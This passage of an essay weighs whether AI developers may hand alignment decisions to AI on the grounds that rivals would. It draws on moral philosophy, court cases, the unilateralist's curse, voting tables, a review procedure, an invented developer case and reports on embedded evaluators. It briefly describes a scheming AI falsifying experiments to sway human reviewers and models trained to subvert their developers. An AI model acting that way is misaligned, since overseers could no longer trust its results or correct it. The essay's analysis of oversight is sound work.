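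Glover also warns against confusing judgments of people with judgments of their acts. We can admire the honesty and courage of someone who refuses and still think the refusal was a mistake. Hindsight is also unreliable here because anyone who looks back on the decision will live in a world that survived it, where either choice is likely to seem safer than it was.

### When refusing might be wrong

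If a developer's handoff really would lower the total risk, refusing leaves other people in more danger. Williams acknowledges that relatives of the dead captives could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the deaths. On this view, the developer may have a duty to hand alignment decisions to AI, and concern for its own innocence would be self-indulgent.

The worked example shows what that duty would involve. Refusing carried a 45% risk of catastrophe and deferring 38%, with an even chance (*k* = 0.5) that the careful developer's AI would remove the danger from the rival in time. The seven-point improvement is the difference between an 18% chance (0.8 × 0.45 × 0.5) that the careful developer prevents a catastrophe its rival would have caused and an 11% chance (0.2 × 0.55) that it causes one that would not otherwise have happened.

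A strict consequentialist subtracts one from the other and defers. Many people think causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one, so they would give the 11% more weight. In this example, they should refuse if they think causing a disaster is more than about 1.6 times as bad as failing to prevent one. The table gives this threshold for two other cases, keeping the risk at 20% for the careful developer's handoff and 50% for the rival's, and the chance that the rival hands off at 90%.

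| Case | Chance of preventing a catastrophe | Chance of causing a new one | Deferring is justified if causing is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5, independent failures | 18% | 11% | 1.6 times as bad |
| *k* = 0.9, independent failures | 32% | 11% | 2.9 times as bad |
| *k* = 0.5, the rival's AI would fail whenever the careful developer's does | 13.5% | 2% | 6.8 times as bad |

The last case is closest to Jim's. The captive Jim shoots would have died anyway, so nobody is worse off because he shoots. If the two developers' AIs would fail for the same reasons, the careful developer rarely harms anyone its rival would have spared, but it does so more often if the AIs would fail independently.

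Jim also knows what will happen, and the captives are begging him to accept. The developer has only rough estimates of its own risk and of *k*, and the people it would endanger haven't asked it to act. Carlsmith doesn't think any private company should be able to expose all of humanity to such a danger. The developer may still have a duty to lower the risk, but his objection is a strong reason to ask for public permission before handing off to fulfil it.

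Williams warns that examples like his leave out other courses of action, and that George's perhaps does so more than Jim's. A developer can also use supervised AI, warn governments or publish its research. It has a duty to hand alignment decisions to AI only if doing so is clearly better than these alternatives.

### Courts and the coal that others would mine

Courts have had to rule on the argument that if one company doesn't mine coal, others will. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales did so in February 2019, in Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning. Gloucester Resources wanted to open a mine near the town of Gloucester and sell the coal to steelmakers. It argued that refusing permission would not reduce the world's emissions, because other mines would supply the coal instead.

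Brian Preston, the court's chief judge, refused permission for the mine. He held that the harm to the landscape and the local community justified refusal, and that the mine's emissions were a further reason. He found that the company had not shown that another mine would take its place, and that countries such as India and Indonesia might follow Australia's lead and turn down new mines too. He also found the company's logic flawed, because a project's unacceptable harm doesn't become acceptable just because some other, uncertain project might do the same harm.

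Other courts have reached different conclusions about the facts. In Coast and Country Association of Queensland v Smith (2016), the Queensland Court of Appeal let stand a finding that power stations would burn as much coal with or without a proposed mine. A year later, in WildEarth Guardians v Bureau of Land Management, a US federal appeals court rejected the government's assumption that refusing new coal leases in Wyoming would make no difference to emissions. The government had no evidence for that assumption, and a smaller supply of coal would normally raise its price and lead buyers to use less.

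The cases suggest that an AI developer who justifies an act by saying a rival would do it anyway is making a factual claim and should have to prove it. They are less helpful if the developer can prove it. Preston considered the replacement in his case speculative, so his ruling doesn't settle what to do about a rival that is certain to go ahead.

The comparison between coal mining and AI also fails in two ways. Steelmakers need only so much coal, so a new mine displaces at least some of another mine's output. A handoff to AI displaces nothing unless it stops the rival, which makes the developer's excuse weaker than the mining company's. But the excuse is stronger in another respect, because a trustworthy AI might make a rival's AI safe, while a new mine can't make other mines cleaner.

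### How the answer depends on the version of the argument

A developer that uses the "no difference" version of the argument can show at most that a handoff is permissible. If the results are the same either way, handing off protects nobody, and even a weak moral reason against it is enough to decide the matter. Glover's reasoning would let the developer do either, and Williams's would support a refusal. A company that still wants to hand off must have some other motive, such as profit or a place in history. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the chance that someone else will build it, but he gives "I want to be part of the action" as an example of misusing that appeal.

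George's colleague used the "better us than them" version of the argument, which depends on there being only one job to fill. The careful developer has a serious moral case if its handoff would prevent the rival's. If both would go ahead, the developer is asking people to accept an extra danger because the rival's is greater.

Refusing to hand over alignment decisions could be wrong only under the "we need the AI's help" version of the argument. In that version, the developer's justification is that it expects to protect people, not that a rival is certain to hand over such decisions anyway. That justification is only as good as the evidence that the developer's AI could protect them.

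## Making the decision without favouring oneself

A developer that says its AI could protect people from rivals has usually gathered and judged the evidence for this itself. It also benefits from that conclusion, because a handoff would speed up its research and please its investors, and it might lose the lead if it refused. Its leaders can read the evidence too favourably even if they are honest.

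### Why several developers can each believe they are the careful one

People judge evidence differently once they know which side they are on, and executives of an AI company always know their side before they read a safety report. In a 1995 experiment, the economist Linda Babcock and her colleagues gave pairs of volunteers the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterwards.

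They also have more at stake than volunteers do. Carlsmith, explaining his own move to Anthropic, warns that a salary, shares and like-minded colleagues can all distort a person's views. He plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He has heard concerns that people at Anthropic are overconfident about how far it will put safety ahead of commercial incentives. He found this hard to assess from outside, and says such faults are hardly unique to Anthropic.

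A developer also knows more about its own safeguards than about its rivals'. Suppose two companies each run ten good checks on their AI and publish four. Each compares its own ten with the other's four and concludes in good faith that it is the careful one. A company knows more about its own near misses too, which ought to make it humbler, but staff can easily blame their own company's lapses on bad luck and a rival's on bad character.

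Impressions inside a company can be a poor guide even to things it could measure. Anthropic's staff, for example, put their own speedup from AI far above METR's estimate for the company. Infobae reports that METR discounted the staff polls because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap shows why a board shouldn't rely on staff impressions, though it doesn't prove that the staff were flattering themselves.

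New AI companies have often claimed to be more careful than their rivals. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly as a safer alternative to Google. In 2021, a group of OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety left and founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and said it would build safer AI, but outside graders have since given it failing grades on safety. Each group may have had good reasons, but each also added a competitor to the race.

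Outsiders may see a company very differently from how it sees itself. In its competitor clause, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rivals. California has sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is only an allegation, and OpenAI may be right about its rivals. But if five developers each believe they are the most careful, four of them are wrong.

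### How the most optimistic estimate decides

Even unbiased developers would hand alignment decisions to AI too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone. In one of their examples, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. Even if every nation cares only about the common good, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

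If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the probability that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if five developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a handoff safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance that at least one hands off by mistake is therefore about 67%. If self-interest raises each developer's chance of error to 30%, the chance of at least one mistaken handoff rises to about 83%.

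The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. A sensible bidder allows for this by offering less. A developer can make a similar correction by asking how much it would trust its estimate if every rival had studied the question and declined. In one calculation by Bostrom and colleagues, a step is as likely to be good as bad, and each actor's estimate has a typical error as large as the step's typical value. An actor deciding alone should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but if four actors could each take the step, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one typical error above zero.

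Voting also helps. If the five developers handed off only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance of a mistaken handoff would fall from 67% to about 6%. But this works only if they make their mistakes independently. If they all trust the same flawed test for scheming, they will be wrong together 20% of the time, whether or not they vote.

A vote can also leave out the sceptics. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people could have developed the ability to take a step but didn't, because they thought the step was a bad idea. A vote among AI companies would have this fault, since people who think nobody should build superintelligence rarely run companies that are trying to build it.

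A careful developer may object that, in the model, a step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, whereas its own handoff would be safer than a rival's. This is a fair criticism of the model, but if developers hand off when they think they are unusually careful, those that most overestimate their own care are especially likely to do so.

### How the argument from rivals spreads the mistake

Once one developer has handed off, the others can justify following without believing that handing off is safe, as long as they think their own handoff would be better than leaving the field to the first. In the example with five developers, if each acts only on its own judgment, an average of one will hand off by mistake. If one mistaken handoff persuades all the rest to follow, the average number of handoffs rises to about 3.4, and most of the developers handing off will have judged the danger correctly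 at first.

A mistaken estimate of a rival can do similar damage. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that splitting uranium atoms might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on such a bomb and told colleagues about the idea. Bostrom and colleagues say that this triggered Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the project tested its first bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May.

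### When caution is the mistake

Giving several people a veto can create the opposite error, where a useful step is blocked. Suppose a handoff would lower the total risk, but each of five reviewers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If any of them can veto it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

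One developer's refusal is not a veto, because its rivals can still go ahead. The reply matters more for how a company sets up its own review. With five reviewers who each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, the voting rule gives these error rates:

| Approvals needed | Chance of approving a harmful handoff | Chance of blocking a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | under 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
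| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | under 0.1% | 67% |

A company that wrongly refuses a handoff can reconsider the following month if it still has some of its lead, but it may never be able to undo a handoff to a scheming AI. That favours requiring four approvals rather than three, unless a rival is so close that a month's delay would be just as hard to undo.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that history doesn't support a rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. But they reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. In any case, Ellsberg gave the public information to judge a policy, whereas a handoff takes away people's ability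 to judge.

### A procedure for the review

A reviewer can't remove a company's interest in the answer, but can make it harder for that interest to influence the result unnoticed. The following steps work best in this order:

1. Write down which version of the argument the company is using. If it claims that its handoff would replace a rival's, it has to show why the rival would stop. If it claims to need the AI's help, it has to say what the AI would do and by when.
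2. Record every estimate as a range, with a date and reasons, before anyone calculates the total risk. People who have seen the total may adjust the inputs until it suits them.
3. Ask outsiders without a stake to estimate what rivals will do and how dangerous it would be. They should not see the company's own figures first.
4. Ask whether the conclusion would survive if a rival made the same case. Reviewers could read the safety evidence with the rival's name on it and list every objection they would raise.
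5. Fix in advance what would reverse the decision, and set a date on which any approval lapses.
6. Compare a full handoff with partial deference, and prefer partial deference where it captures most of the benefit.

### Partial deference as a middle course

A company can defer to AI on the tasks where checking takes the most time and keep people in charge where a mistake would be hardest to undo. Redwood Research gives the example of AIs that are safe to trust with everything except strategic choices. People could keep making those choices until later AIs were good enough to take over.

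The safety project discussed earlier takes a human team 100 days, 20 of them spent checking. With an AI that works thirty times faster, keeping all the human checks limits the speedup to about 4.4 times, and dropping them all raises it to about 37 times. If 15 of the 20 days go on checking code and routine experiments, and five on deciding whether the results show that a model is safe, the company could drop only the routine checks and finish about 13 times faster than the human team. That would save three quarters of the checking time, and people would still make the most important decision, whether the model is safe.

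This arrangement is weak because people would be judging evidence the AI had produced, and a scheming AI could sway their verdict by falsifying the experiments. The company would therefore have to rerun a random sample of the experiments itself, or keep limited controls that would catch at least the less subtle kinds of misbehaviour.

Partial deference may also not last. Redwood Research advises moving to full deference once the AIs can be relied on to make their successors safer and wiser, because human work could quickly become too slow to compete. A company in a close race may feel that pressure well before its AIs are ready. It should put each extension of the AI's authority through the same review, or it may drift into full deference.

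### An invented case

Alder is an imaginary developer whose staff propose a handoff because a rival, Birch, will hand off in four months. In their memo, they estimate the risk of Alder's handoff at 10%, with a range of 5% to 30%, and the risk of Birch's at 60%. They also estimate a 90% chance that Birch will hand off regardless of what Alder does, and a 50% chance that Alder's AI would remove the danger in time.

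The memo argues that refusing would make no difference. Alder's board notices that the figures depend instead on the claim that Alder needs its AI's help, and it makes the staff write down what that help would be. The staff answer that the AI would develop an alignment method and persuade Birch to use it.

Outside forecasters who haven't seen the memo put the chance that Birch hands off at 60% and the risk if it does at 50%. With those figures, deferring still looks better, but only if the risk of Alder's own handoff is below about 18%, and the staff's range goes up to 30%. The board then asks the staff how they would respond if Birch claimed a 10% risk on the same evidence. The staff admit they would answer that a scheming AI could pass those tests, and they raise their own figure to 20%.

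The board now asks about partial deference, in which the AI would run alignment experiments without waiting for approval, while people decided which results to trust and when to train a successor. The staff estimate that this arrangement carries a 5% risk and has a 30% chance of removing the danger from Birch. The table shows the total risk at each stage.

| Stage of the review | Refusing | Full handoff | Partial deference |
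|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's first memo | 54% | 34% | not considered |
| Outsiders estimate Birch's plans and risk | 30% | 24% | not considered |
| Alder doubles the estimate of its own risk | 30% | 32% | 25% |
| Birch postpones its project | 15% | 26% | 15% |

The board approves partial deference for three months. It agrees to withdraw approval if staff fail to catch errors that testers plant in the AI's work, or if the forecasters' estimate for Birch falls below 40%. Two months later Birch postpones its project and the estimate falls to 30%. Partial deference no longer lowers the total risk, so the board ends it.

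The same review could fail without anyone lying. Every new draft of the memo might put Birch four months away, whatever has happened since the last one. The staff might record each rumour that Birch is speeding up and leave out the postponement. When the forecasters doubt Birch's plans, the staff might replace Birch with another rival in the memo, or go back to arguing that refusal makes no difference. They might also narrow the range for Alder's own risk although nobody has run a new test.

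A reviewer can look for these signs by comparing the first memo with the latest one. Real evidence about a rival should sometimes be reassuring. If every revision over several months has strengthened the case for a handoff, the company is probably selecting its evidence.

### What boards, evaluators and auditors could do today

A board can already demand a written argument with dated estimates, set the conditions for reversing the decision, and limit what the AI may do. But directors often hold shares or answer to people who do, so they can't judge the decision as someone without a stake would.

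Embedded evaluators can test a developer's claims about itself. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its risk assessment teams, but no access to its models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

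Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether models have attempted this during internal use. The answers bear directly on the risk of the developer's own handoff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may arise during a company's internal use of a model, often long before release. A handoff would also happen at that stage.

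Evaluators would have more trouble finding out whether the people who approve an AI's decisions still understand them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI told the broadcaster that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

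Some evaluators also have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture could still run useful technical tests, but a board that wants a disinterested opinion on a handoff should ask an evaluator without such ties.

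No existing body is well placed to estimate what rivals will do. An evaluator inside Alder learns nothing about Birch. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle compare them. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, and a contract that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Such rules protect trade secrets, but they also obstruct the comparison that the argument from rivals depends on. Until that changes, outsiders will have to forecast from public evidence and give wide ranges.

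Auditors could check whether a company recorded its estimates before deciding, kept them up to date and followed its own conditions for reversing the decision. These checks are ordinary work for auditors and need no expertise in alignment. Auditors could not certify that an AI isn't scheming, because nobody has a reliable test for that.

None of these outsiders can stop a handoff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. For example, Ajeya Cotra's opinion that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy doesn't bind the company. In a reply to METR, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised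 the company's own analysis of where it stood against that policy. Anthropic may well reach the same conclusion as Cotra, but it still decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. A board could give up some of that power by naming an outside body whose finding would suspend a handoff, and by publishing the agreement so that everyone could see if the company broke it.
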